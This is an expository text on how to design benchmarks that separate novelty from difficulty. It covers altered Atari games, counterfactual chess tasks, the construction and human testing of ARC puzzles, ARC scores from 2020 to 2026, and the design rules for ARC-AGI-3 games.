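Both policies can earn the same reward in training. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with PPO, the policy-learning algorithm used in the Procgen and CartPole tests, averaged 16.0 on original Pong and −12.6 with the lazy enemy. The score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so the agents went from winning to losing even though the opponent was easier. Agents that had trained with the lazy enemy scored 18.1.

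Importance maps of the unaltered game may not reveal this shortcut. An importance map, also called a saliency map, highlights the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, but it does not show how the agent uses them. On Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent that copied the enemy's height could produce much the same map as one that tracked the ball and aimed it away from the enemy, so an observer could easily mistake the first for the second.

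Changing the enemy's behaviour separates these explanations because they predict different results. HackAtari cites earlier work that hid the enemy's paddle completely, and agents again failed to catch the ball. LazyEnemy is probably the cleaner test, because hiding the paddle also changes how the game looks, whereas a stationary paddle looks normal in any single frame.

However, this test doesn't fully isolate copying. The agent receives the last four frames together, so it can detect that the paddle has stopped moving, and it won't have seen that combination of frames in training. The lava world showed that unfamiliar input can make a policy's actions more or less arbitrary. To distinguish copying from arbitrary behavior, a researcher could record where the agent's paddle goes. If it stays level with the enemy's paddle while the ball goes elsewhere, the agent is copying the enemy. If it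 drifts to one edge whatever the enemy does, something else has gone wrong.

### Making the game easier for people

Making a game harder is a poor way to show that an agent lacks some human ability, because people may also do worse when the game becomes faster or more crowded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing agents on simplified versions of games they were trained on. A person who can cross a busy road in Freeway should have no trouble when the cars stop. If the agent then fails to cross, added difficulty can't be the reason.

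In a small 2024 study that made such a comparison, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, with three random seeds. At least three people practised on the original games and then played both versions. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
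| Freeway: cars in a column | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite: ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
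| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The PPO agents scored lower after every change, while people scored higher after all but one. The exception was losing the use of an arm in Boxing, where people's lower score makes sense because the change doesn't simplify the game.

Some of the human results are weak evidence. People played Pong badly before the change and about as badly after it. On the changed version, LazyEnemy, they scored almost the same as the PPO agents that had lost their shortcut. The scores show that the change didn't hurt people's play, but not that people play better than the agents. In Freeway, painting all the cars one colour shouldn't make the road easier to cross, yet people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3, which could be due to practice or to the very small number of players. A study can reduce the effect of practice on the comparison by having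 half the players start with each version.

The comparison of PPO agents is stronger because agents trained on the altered versions of Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing did about as well on those versions as agents trained on the original games did on the originals. The algorithm could learn the altered versions, so the original agents' poor scores on them mainly reflect what those agents had learned before.

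The 2025 study covers many more players. Delfosse and colleagues trained most agents for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as in 2024, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to short training. They compared several algorithms and two kinds of input. Pixel-based agents received the screen image, as in the earlier experiments, while object-centric agents received information about the game's objects, such as the position of each paddle. Two of the object-centric agents trained for only 40 million frames, so differences between them and the pixel-based agents could come from the kind of input, the amount of training, or both.

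Delfosse and colleagues report large performance drops on simplified versions of the training games, across multiple algorithms and architectures. On their project page, Delfosse and Blüml report that agents failed to cross the road in Freeway when no cars were moving, and failed to catch the ball in Pong when the enemy was easier to beat.

An object-centric agent may still learn such a shortcut. It doesn't have to find the ball among thousands of pixels, but its list of objects also includes the enemy's paddle, and following the paddle's position is no harder than following the ball's. A list of objects should help more when the change is to a colour or background that the list leaves out.

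People generally maintained or improved their scores on the simplified games, except in BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man. The results for those two games shouldn't count as cases where agents failed at something people found simple. A designer may think a change simplifies a game when it interferes with something players had learned, so only a test with human players can show whether the change makes the game easier for them. In the 2024 study, people had done better with a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man, but their scores varied too much for the average rise to mean much.

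The May 2025 version of the paper gives inconsistent counts of participants and game variations. It reports that 160 people completed the study and that the researchers kept data from 128 of them, but the results refer to 134. The text mentions 30 game variations, while a figure caption and a table give 32. Neither discrepancy is large enough to cast doubt on the main finding, but anyone replicating the study would need to know which players and variations the averages include.

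Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that developers could overfit to the published variations, and the 2024 results show how easily this can happen. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1 on it, but that score doesn't measure how they would cope with a different change, such as an enemy that moves in the opposite direction to the ball. A reader who saw only the score might mistake it for evidence of robustness.

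They also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the variations. Two changes can both be called "simplifications" but make a game easier by very different amounts. People's average score on Frostbite rose about sixfold when the ice stopped moving, while their average on Space Invaders rose by only 13% when the shields were removed. An average over both changes would treat them as equivalent. Human-normalised scores, which put each game on a scale set by human performance, make games easier to compare but don't measure how much a change has simplified a game.

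The paper's title is broader than its evidence supports. The agents had learned one fixed version of a single game from scratch, while the people had a lifetime of experience with balls, roads and other games. The results are good evidence that this kind of training produces agents that depend on accidental features of a game, but much weaker evidence about agents that trained on many games or began with a large language model.

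### Changing the rules for a language model

A language model has probably read the rules of chess, thousands of recorded games and extensive commentary. It may answer a chess question by applying the rules or by repeating patterns that usually fit. Changing a rule helps testers tell which it is doing, much as stopping the enemy's paddle does for an agent playing Pong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed an assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks, including arithmetic and chess, for *Reasoning or Reciting?*, an early study of what they called counterfactual tasks. In the chess task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to say whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. The models often retained some ability on the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. The design is still useful, though the models are now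 several generations old and their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Its most important feature is that some answers change while the reasoning stays about equally hard. Here are four possible first moves for White:

| Move | Ordinary chess | Knights and bishops swapped |
|---|---|---|
| e2 to e4 | Legal | Legal |
| a1 to a3 | Illegal | Illegal |
| g1 to f3 | Legal, as a knight's move | Illegal, because a bishop is on g1 |
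| f1 to e3 | Illegal for a bishop | Legal, because a knight is on f1 |

The first two moves are poor tests of the new arrangement because a model can ignore it and still answer correctly. The last two require it to use the change. A test needs both kinds, with separate scores, as three hypothetical models show:

| Model | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies ordinary chess | 100% | 0% | 50% |
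| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Applies the new arrangement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model with perfect knowledge of chess that ignores the change gets the same average as a model with none, but the two differ in the second column.

Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check the models' comprehension of the altered condition. For chess, one such question could be which piece starts on g1. If a model answers "a knight", it has not taken in the instruction, and its mistakes on longer questions are weak evidence about its reasoning. If it answers "a bishop" but then allows that bishop to jump to f3, it has understood the new position but failed to apply it.

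Even swapping the knights and bishops may not be entirely new to a model, because the resulting arrangement is one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960, a well-known variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. A model's training data could therefore contain games that begin from it. A researcher who wants an unfamiliar rule should search existing variants first, since people have been inventing them for centuries and many obvious changes have already been named and played.

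Changing how a piece moves alters a game more than changing where it starts. If chess rooks could move at most three squares, that would affect which attacks work, which endgames are winnable and how much a rook is worth. A model might follow the new rule perfectly and still play badly because its judgement of positions comes from ordinary chess. Scoring legal moves and good moves separately would distinguish this from a failure to follow the rule.

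Testing a language model as an agent over a whole game adds two complications. First, if the software lists the legal moves at each turn, the agent never has to apply the new movement rule to find them, though it still has to plan with that rule. Second, an opponent program built for ordinary chess may make illegal moves or misjudge positions under the new rules. If it plays worse than before, the agent's results could improve even though the agent is also playing worse. The test builder needs an opponent that knows the altered rules, and should measure the opponent's strength under both sets of rules.

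In all these tests, the model is told what has changed, so they measure whether it can follow a stated rule instead of a familiar one. Leaving the agent to discover the new rule would test adaptation, but the agent would need enough moves and feedback to discover it.

### Checking an edit before using it

Faults in an altered game can be mistaken for faults in the agent. The most basic check is whether the game can still be won. Training a new agent on the altered version is a convenient way to find out, provided the agent learns to win. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy beat the enemy easily, so LazyEnemy passes this check.

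If the new agent fails, the game may still be winnable. PPO agents scored zero on Kangaroo without enemies and on Donkey Kong without barrels, even after training on those versions, while people did very well. Farebrother and colleagues altered Freeway to have heavier traffic and a harsher penalty for collisions, and a DQN agent trained on it from scratch scored 0.0 after 50 million frames. An agent first trained on the default game with regularisation, then on the altered game for 50 million frames, reached 25.4. The crossing was possible, but an agent that started from scratch rarely received the reward it needed to learn. A recorded human win or a simple scripted solution is better proof that a game can be won.

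These cases also show a limit of the method for separating novelty from difficulty. In Kangaroo, the original agent and the agent trained without enemies both scored zero, so the method attributes the entire loss of 1,838 points to a harder game. But people found the game much easier without enemies, and it became harder only to learn with PPO. The agent trained in the altered game is a useful reference only if it learned to play that game.

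The next check is for impossible states. Writing to memory can put a game into a state that its own program would never produce, such as a character inside a wall. In Pong, for example, changing one of the two cells for the enemy paddle may leave the other as it was, so the screen could show the paddle in one place while the program treats it as being somewhere else. The builder should read the cells again after the next step to see whether the change lasted, then play the altered game for a long time and watch for objects that overlap, disappear or get stuck. Including random actions helps, because a competent player may never reach the part of the game that breaks.

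Finally, the builder has to check whether the alteration changed anything else. In Kangaroo, for example, the manual says that the mother kangaroo should rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents could score 4.5 times as much by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the route to the joey safe but also takes away the agent's main source of points. If an agent then scores zero, it is hard to tell from the score alone whether it is unable to climb to the joey or never had a reason to learn. When the researchers also let agents start at random on the first, second or third floor, so that some began closer to the joey, agents did learn to reach it.

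Some side effects are easier to predict. The shields in Space Invaders block the player's shots as well as the enemy's, so removing them leaves the player more exposed but also clears the line of fire. People did slightly better without the shields, while the PPO agents did worse.

For a visual edit, the builder should check the image the agent receives. Atari agents usually get a small greyscale image, in which two colours that look very different to a person can have almost the same brightness. An agent would hardly notice a swap between such colours, so a steady score wouldn't show that it can handle a visual change. Turning bright cars black could instead make them blend into a dark road, and the score could fall because the cars are harder to see.

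To look for side effects, the builder can run the original and altered games from the same starting state with the same actions, and compare all the memory cells after each step. At first, only the cells that the builder meant to change should differ. Later differences are normal, since a paddle that stops moving will eventually miss a ball, but the builder should be able to trace each one back to the edit. The builder should also run the agent with the editing software installed but every change switched off, and check that the agent's score matches its score on the original game.

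## Writing new abstract-reasoning puzzles

A test builder can write small puzzles that each have a new rule instead of altering a game. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019 and later renamed ARC-AGI-1.

In each ARC task, the solver sees usually about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solvers originally had three attempts at each test input and now have two. They have to adapt during the test because the examples are their only source for the rule, though they don't act step by step as in a game.

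Here is a small invented task in this format. Dots are black cells, and the letters stand for blue, red and green.

```
          Input      Output

Pair 1    R . . .    . . . R
          . . . .    . . . .
          B . . .    . . . B

Pair 2    . . G .    . . . G
          . R . .    . . . R
          . . . .    . . . .

Pair 3    B . R .    . . B R
          . . . .    . . . .
          . G . .    . . . G

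Test      . B . .    ?
          G . R .
          . . . .
```

In the first pair, both coloured cells move from the left edge to the right edge, which could be either sliding or mirroring. The second pair rules out mirroring, because that would put the green cell in the second column and it ends up in the fourth. So the cells seem to slide right. In the third pair, two cells share a row, and the red one stops at the edge while the blue one stops against it. In the test, the blue cell therefore slides to the end of the top row. In the middle row, red slides to the end and green stops beside it, which gives two black cells, then green, then red.

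### Why every task has its own rule

Chollet (2019) built the corpus around a definition of intelligence. A high score at one skill is weak evidence of intelligence, he argues, because developers can get it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form:

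efficiency ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the tasks a system masters are from what it was prepared for. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it has practised. If two systems both solve half of a test, but one practised on 100 similar tasks and the other on 100,000, the first acquired the skill more efficiently, which their scores alone would not show.

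A fair test therefore has to control priors and experience. ARC limits experience by showing only a few examples of each task and giving every task its own rule, so that practice on one should help little with the next. Chollet also advises against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, because practice alone could then produce a high score.

Priors are harder to control because no solver starts with nothing. Chollet restricts them to core knowledge priors, an idea from developmental psychology that refers to basic notions nearly all people share. These cover objects that persist and affect each other on contact, small numbers and comparisons, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. Children typically acquire these notions before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's competition (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Accounts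 differ on whether the list also includes agents that pursue goals. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on ARC's second version (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), includes goal-directedness, while *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) counts it as core knowledge but not among the priors that Chollet assumed.

### How much knowledge the tasks assume

The main objection to this design is that a builder can't easily confine a task to core knowledge. Chollet acknowledged that the corpus might not capture the core-knowledge priors well. Even the notion of an "object" is open-ended, and Moskvichev and colleagues point out that recognising one in a grid can depend on context. They also note that black represents the background only by human convention.

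The sliding task has a problem of this kind. In the numbers that programs receive, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. The top row of the third pair is 1, 0, 2, 0 in the input and 0, 0, 1, 2 in the output. "Sort the numbers in each row from lowest to highest" fits that row and every other row in the three pairs. In the test, however, sorting puts red before green, while sliding puts green before red. A person is unlikely to think of sorting, because colours have no obvious order. But nothing in the numbers favours sliding, so marking a program's sorted answer wrong would penalise it for not processing the grid as a person does.

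ARC's defenders can reply that comparing programs with people requires priors to be shared and stated, not absent. The public training tasks are supposed to demonstrate every prior that the hidden tasks require, so a program can learn from them that black usually means "empty". Some evidence also comes from testing people on ARC's second version, where Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or any other trait they recorded.

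That result supports the claim that the puzzles need no specialist knowledge. It is weaker evidence that everyone shares the necessary priors, since most of the sessions took place in San Diego and all the participants worked on computers. The training tasks only partly solve the problem for machines, because a program that learns a human convention from them is gaining through experience what people already have as a prior.

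*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate worry that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A test builder can avoid this problem by treating a score on new ARC tasks only as evidence of how well an agent infers rules from a few coloured grids, and using other tests to support any wider claim.

### From a concept to a finished task

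A builder starts by choosing a concept for the rule, such as symmetry, containment or movement. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, and sorted them by their main operation. Nine are about physics, such as gravity or bouncing, eight about rotation, reflection and similar changes, and seven about connecting shapes or finding paths. A count like this shows which concepts have few tasks. It can also draw attention to doubtful choices, such as the kind of P-ARC task that involves completing a sudoku, which gives a head start to anyone who has done sudoku before.

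The next step is to write the examples, and each one should rule out a plausible mistake. If the sliding task had only its first pair, at least four rules would fit, and each would put the blue test cell in a different place:

| Rule that fits the first pair | Final column of the blue test cell |
|---|---|
| Slide to the right edge | 4 |
| Mirror each row | 3 |
| Move three columns right, wrapping round the edge | 1 |
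| Swap the first and last columns | 2 |

The second pair leaves sliding as the only possible rule. The third pair is necessary because the test has two coloured cells in one row, and without that pair a solver couldn't know whether the cells should end up side by side or keep the gap between them.

The sorting rule survives all three pairs, but changing one row of the third pair eliminates it:

```
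                   Input      Output
Old bottom row     . G . .    . . . G
New bottom row     G . B .    . . G B
```

In numbers, the new row goes from 3, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 3, 1, whereas sorting from lowest to highest would have given 0, 0, 1, 3. Ordering the colours from highest to lowest doesn't work either, because the top row has them in the opposite order. A person still sees the same sliding rule, and a program that reads numbers now has evidence for it too.

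A puzzle's author can check that no other reasonable rule fits the examples, but can't exclude every possible rule, since somebody could always propose "slide right, except in the test". Because the author already knows the answer, other people should attempt the task and explain their solutions. If two of them independently give the same "wrong" grid, they may have found a second rule. Moskvichev and colleagues discovered a few ambiguous tasks in their set only after testing it on people. They also found tasks where copying the input gave the right answer.

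The builder should then try to solve the task by brute force. A search program has a list of grid operations, such as rotating the grid or extracting the largest object. It chains them together, keeps any chain that turns every example input into its output, and applies that chain to the test input. The program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 had 142 operations. It searched selectively, but even trying every chain would be cheap for short rules:

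| Operations in the chain | Possible chains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 142 |
| 2 | 20,164 |
| 3 | about 2.9 million |
| 4 | about 407 million |

The sliding task would fail this check, because "slide everything right" is a single operation. The builder could drop it or make the direction depend on something in the grid, such as the colour of a corner cell. The search can also help find ambiguity, because two chains may fit all the examples but give different answers to the test. When that happens, the builder should look at both. A search that included sorting would have caught the problem with the third pair.

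Many tasks in the first version would probably have failed too. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variants of brute-force search. Although the combined figure overstates what any one program could do, it suggests that brute-force search could solve nearly half the tasks, so solving them is weak evidence of abstract reasoning.

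### Testing on people and matching the sets

Two people tested the private tasks for the first version. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, 407 people attempted candidate tasks in three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and succeeded in 62% of them, with a median time of 2.3 minutes.

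The builders had deliberately written more tasks than they needed. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. The strictness of that rule depends on how many people tried the task, and for the final tasks this ranged from 2 to 10. Suppose each person has a 25% chance of solving a difficult task. If two people try it, the chance that both succeed is about 6%. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

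1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.76.

The same task would usually fail with two testers and usually pass with ten. Builders can avoid this inconsistency by giving every task the same number of testers.

People can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 in the sense that at least two people solved each task in the evaluation sets. This was a condition for including a task, so the 100% figure shows that every task is solvable, but not that a typical person would solve all of them. Averaged by task, 75% of attempts succeeded.

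Reviewers also compared the remaining tasks by eye and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two of them. The builders then divided the tasks among a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for the competition, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. In the first version, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to compare across sets.

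The sets' difficulty for people is matched only approximately. If five people attempt each of 120 tasks and 75% of attempts succeed, the average has a standard error of nearly two percentage points from chance alone. Sets that are equally hard for people may also differ in difficulty for machines, so a builder should also compare several machine solvers' scores on the sets.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version but changed the kind of rule. Most of the older tasks had one main transformation, such as "objects fall down", and people could often solve them almost at once. The newer tasks tend to combine several. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In others, the solver has to place objects one after another, with each position depending on the last, or stack shapes on a side that depends on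 the colour of their outline. Some tasks use symbols whose meaning is set within the task, such as a rectangle with a certain number of holes that gives the colour for every shape with that many holes.

### Variations on a concept and generated examples

A set of unique tasks covers many rules but gives little evidence about whether a solver understands any one concept. A solver that gets a single counting puzzle right may have used some regularity in the grid other than the count. ConceptARC therefore tests each of 16 concepts, including "copy", "count" and "inside and outside", with ten hand-written tasks. Each task has three test inputs, which gives 30 per concept and 480 in total. The tasks are intentionally easier than those in the original ARC.

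Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people and the two leading programs from the 2020 competition on ConceptARC. People averaged at least 83% on every concept. The winning program scored 77% on extending lines to a boundary but only 23% on copying. The two programs had scored 21% and 19% on the original hidden tasks, but on ConceptARC the winner averaged about 23 points higher per concept. The easier tasks separated the programs better because both could solve enough of them for a difference to show.

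Such a set is somewhat less novel, because the 16 concepts all come from Chollet's published tasks and a solver that has worked through several tasks about copying may guess what the next one is about. It also takes as much work to write as any other hand-made set. Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a program could write interesting variations unless it already understood the concept.

Programs can, however, make new examples of an existing rule. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024) presents RE-ARC, a collection of generators for the first version's 400 training tasks. Each generator comes with a verifier, a second program that applies the rule to any valid input, so RE-ARC can discard generated examples whose output doesn't match the verifier's. *ARC-GEN* (2025) covers the same tasks but is designed to keep new examples similar to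 the originals. Its examples pass RE-ARC's verifiers on every task, so the two collections largely implement the same rules.

Beger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task whose original grids are all three by three cells. Each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. ARC-GEN keeps to this format. RE-ARC also generates wider grids, where it divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the one cell that differs. This extension is consistent with the original examples, but nothing in them would lead a solver to expect it.

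A generator can make a clear task ambiguous, which can greatly lower scores. When Beger and colleagues asked five models to write a program for each task's rule, between 57% and 79% of the programs passed a check that used the original examples and new ones similar to them. Only about 3% passed on RE-ARC's wider range. A tester who used only RE-ARC might conclude that the models had understood almost nothing, even though the examples didn't show how to handle the wider grids.

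Generated examples help measure how reliably a solver applies one rule, but they add no new rules. If a solver succeeds on 50 of 100 rules, the standard error of its success rate on new rules is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Ten thousand more examples of the same 100 rules would leave most of that uncertainty. A public generator also supplies the unlimited practice that Chollet wanted to prevent. P-ARC tries to combine the two methods by giving each new hand-written task its own generator and verifier. Someone other than the task's author inspected at least 50 generated examples to check that they followed the intended rule.

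### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Most methods did poorly on the first version for about four years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, gives the scores up to February 2026. The earlier figures in this table come from the competition's organisers.

| Date | Version | Solver | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner | 20% | Private set |
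| Early 2024 | 1 | Best result so far | About 34% | Organisers' figure |
| Late 2024 | 1 | The ARChitects, competition winner | 53.5% | Private set |
| Late 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 76% and 88% | Semi-private set, unreleased model |
| May 2025 | 2 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Semi-private set |
| Late 2025 | 2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | Private set |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Verified by ARC Prize |
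| Late 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | Leaderboard figure in the survey |
| February 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Above 96% | Leaderboard figure in the survey |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Leaderboard figure in the survey |

The last three figures are less certain than the two that ARC Prize (2025) lists as verified. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates verified from community results, but warns that scores marked "preview" are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. This matters because a released model can score lower than its preview, as o3 did when it scored only 53% on the first version at its medium setting.

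The solvers also had very different resources. Competition entries run without internet access on a budget of about $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each. The two o3 preview scores cost an estimated $200 and $20,000 per task. Poetiq's harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory and tools, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. An upward trend across all these results would therefore reflect better software and larger budgets as well as better models.

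When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, o3 scored 53% on version 1 of the benchmark and 3% on version 2, where Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise. Less than a year later, the best reported score on version 2 was above 80%. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe this kind of overfitting raises scores but can't measure by how much.

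Models score lower on new tasks even when the format stays the same. Beger and colleagues tested five models from 2026, which produced the correct output for 63% to 89% of the public training tasks from the first version of ARC and 17% to 64% of the tasks in P-ARC. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them on P-ARC, fell from 88% to 64%. Part of the drop could be due to harder puzzles, because Beger and colleagues judge P-ARC to be harder than the first version of ARC and easier than the second. Two or three team members tried each task, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it, so there is no independent human score that could separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

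## Building new games with unstated rules

An agent in a game with unstated rules has to gather evidence by acting, whereas the solver of a static puzzle has all the evidence at the start and knows what kind of answer to give. The agent presses a key to find out what the key does, and it may not know what counts as winning until it has won. Exploring can also reduce its chance of winning, because a move may use up one of a limited number of steps or lead to a position from which the agent can no longer win.

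ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, uses new games with unstated rules. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games require: exploring, modeling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

### What the agent sees and does

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. If its last move set something in motion, it gets a short series of grids that show the movement. It then chooses one action. It can press one of five keys, undo, or select any cell by its coordinates, but each game uses only some of these actions. Nothing moves while the agent is thinking, so slow reactions don't matter. The level ends when the agent meets the unstated winning condition.

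*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, one of six games in the 2025 preview. On the first level, the agent moves around the board and uses an object that changes the shape of a key until the key fits the exit door. The second level adds items that refill the supply of steps, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By the eighth, the agent can see only part of the board. A player who has finished one level therefore knows most, but not all, of what the next requires.

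### From a concept to an accepted game

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make the games. Each one went through four stages:

1. **Specification.** A developer describes the concept, and the team reviews it before anyone writes code, when a design problem is still cheap to fix.
2. **Internal test.** The developer builds a prototype and tries it out with members of the team.
3. **External test.** Members of the public play the game without instructions. If fewer than two of the ten players complete every level, the game goes back to its developer, who can watch recordings to see where people got stuck.
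4. **Acceptance.** The game is finished, and the team assigns it to one of the benchmark's sets.

Members of the public tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135. Thinking of new ideas was often harder than programming them. Developers got the most done when they worked on three or four games at once, because they could sketch one while another was waiting for testers.

The team began with Unity, a widely used game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own in Python, with a target of at least 1,000 frames per second. The speed is useful for automated checks, some of which run for a million steps, or about 17 minutes at the target speed.

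The developers followed a shared set of design rules:

| Rule | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Use only core knowledge priors, including the idea that some things pursue goals | Players need no specialist knowledge |
| No letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go" | Players can't read the goal off the screen |
| Several mechanics in every game | Learning a single trick is not enough |
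| An easy first level | It teaches the controls without words |
| Later levels combine what earlier ones taught | Difficulty comes from reasoning, not obscurity |
| People can finish within about 20 minutes | One session can cover several games |

A mechanic is a rule about how something in the game behaves, such as a block sliding until it hits a wall. The Foundation considers it a mistake to design a game around one mechanic and simply make the boards bigger, presumably because an agent that understood the first level would have nothing left to discover. Each game is supposed to have at least six levels, although the paper's scoring section assumes five. The Foundation publicly identifies each game only by a four-character code, because the developers' informal names could reveal the goal.

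These rules can keep pictures of keys out of a game, but players may still recognize an object that works like a key. Rudakov and colleagues use the words "key" and "door" to describe ls20, which come naturally to anyone who has played a game where the right object opens the exit. Such a player starts with more than core knowledge, and so does a language model that has read about hundreds of video games.

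### The novelty test

Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the benchmark. As a practical test, the developers considered whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Write L(A) and L(B) for the lengths of the separate programs and L(A, B) for the length of the program that solves both. The games fail the test if

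L(A, B) ≤ 0.5 × [L(A) + L(B)].

The idea is that a programmer needs to write the code for a shared mechanic only once. Here are three pairs of games, with invented program lengths in lines:

| Pair | A alone | B alone | Joined | One program for both | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game in different colours | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% | Too similar |
| Same movement, different goals | 200 | 200 | 400 | 280 | 30% | Passes |
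| B includes everything in A | 100 | 300 | 400 | 300 | 25% | Passes |

In the last pair, the program for B already solves A, so A adds nothing new, yet the pair passes comfortably. This weakness comes from the test itself rather than the chosen numbers. Any program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the combined program is therefore at least as long as the longer of them. It can be half the joined length only if the two separate programs are equally long and the combined program is no longer than either. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice the test may reject a few more pairs, but it is still lenient, and the pairs it rejects will mostly be near-copies.

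A stricter test would divide the number of lines saved by the length of the shorter program. In the table, that gives 200/200 = 100% for the recoloured game, 120/200 = 60% for the pair with shared movement, and 100/100 = 100% for the game contained in another. A limit of, say, 80% would reject both redundant pairs.

The result also depends on the programming language. If two maze games both require a search for the shortest path, sharing that code saves many lines in a language where the programmer has to write the search, but almost none in a language with a built-in command for it. A set of 135 games also contains 9,045 pairs, far too many to write a combined program for each, so developers still have to judge which pairs look alike.

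A more serious gap is that the test compares the games with each other and not with a model's training data. Suppose a builder recreated Tetris and Sokoban, in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse. The pair would pass because their solutions share very little code, although any large language model's training data probably includes a lot of text about both games. The developers were also told to avoid similarities with existing games, but they could only avoid games they knew. A builder could ask experienced players after each session whether the game reminded them of another, and ask several language models the same about its opening screens. Neither check could reveal whether a company had trained its model on thousands of games made to resemble the benchmark.

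### Checking that luck is not enough

A level may have an unintended easy route to victory, so the Foundation had a program play each game at random and watched for wins:

| Random run | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 steps | The program wins no level by accident |
| 1,000,000 steps | The program wins no level after the tutorial |
| 1,000,000 steps across all levels | No crashes, faulty frames or inconsistent hidden states |

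The developers also replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions still led to the same result.

A more precise check uses a state graph, a map of every state the game can reach. Each distinct state is a point, and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. The software starts at the beginning of a level and follows the available actions, adding a point for each new state and merging routes that lead to the same state. It stops when it has explored everything or reached a limit on steps, time or size.

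The graph makes it possible to calculate how likely a random player is to win. If a state s offers k actions that lead to states s₁ to sₖ, the chance of winning from s is the average of the chances from those states:

P(s) = [P(s₁) + … + P(sₖ)] / k,

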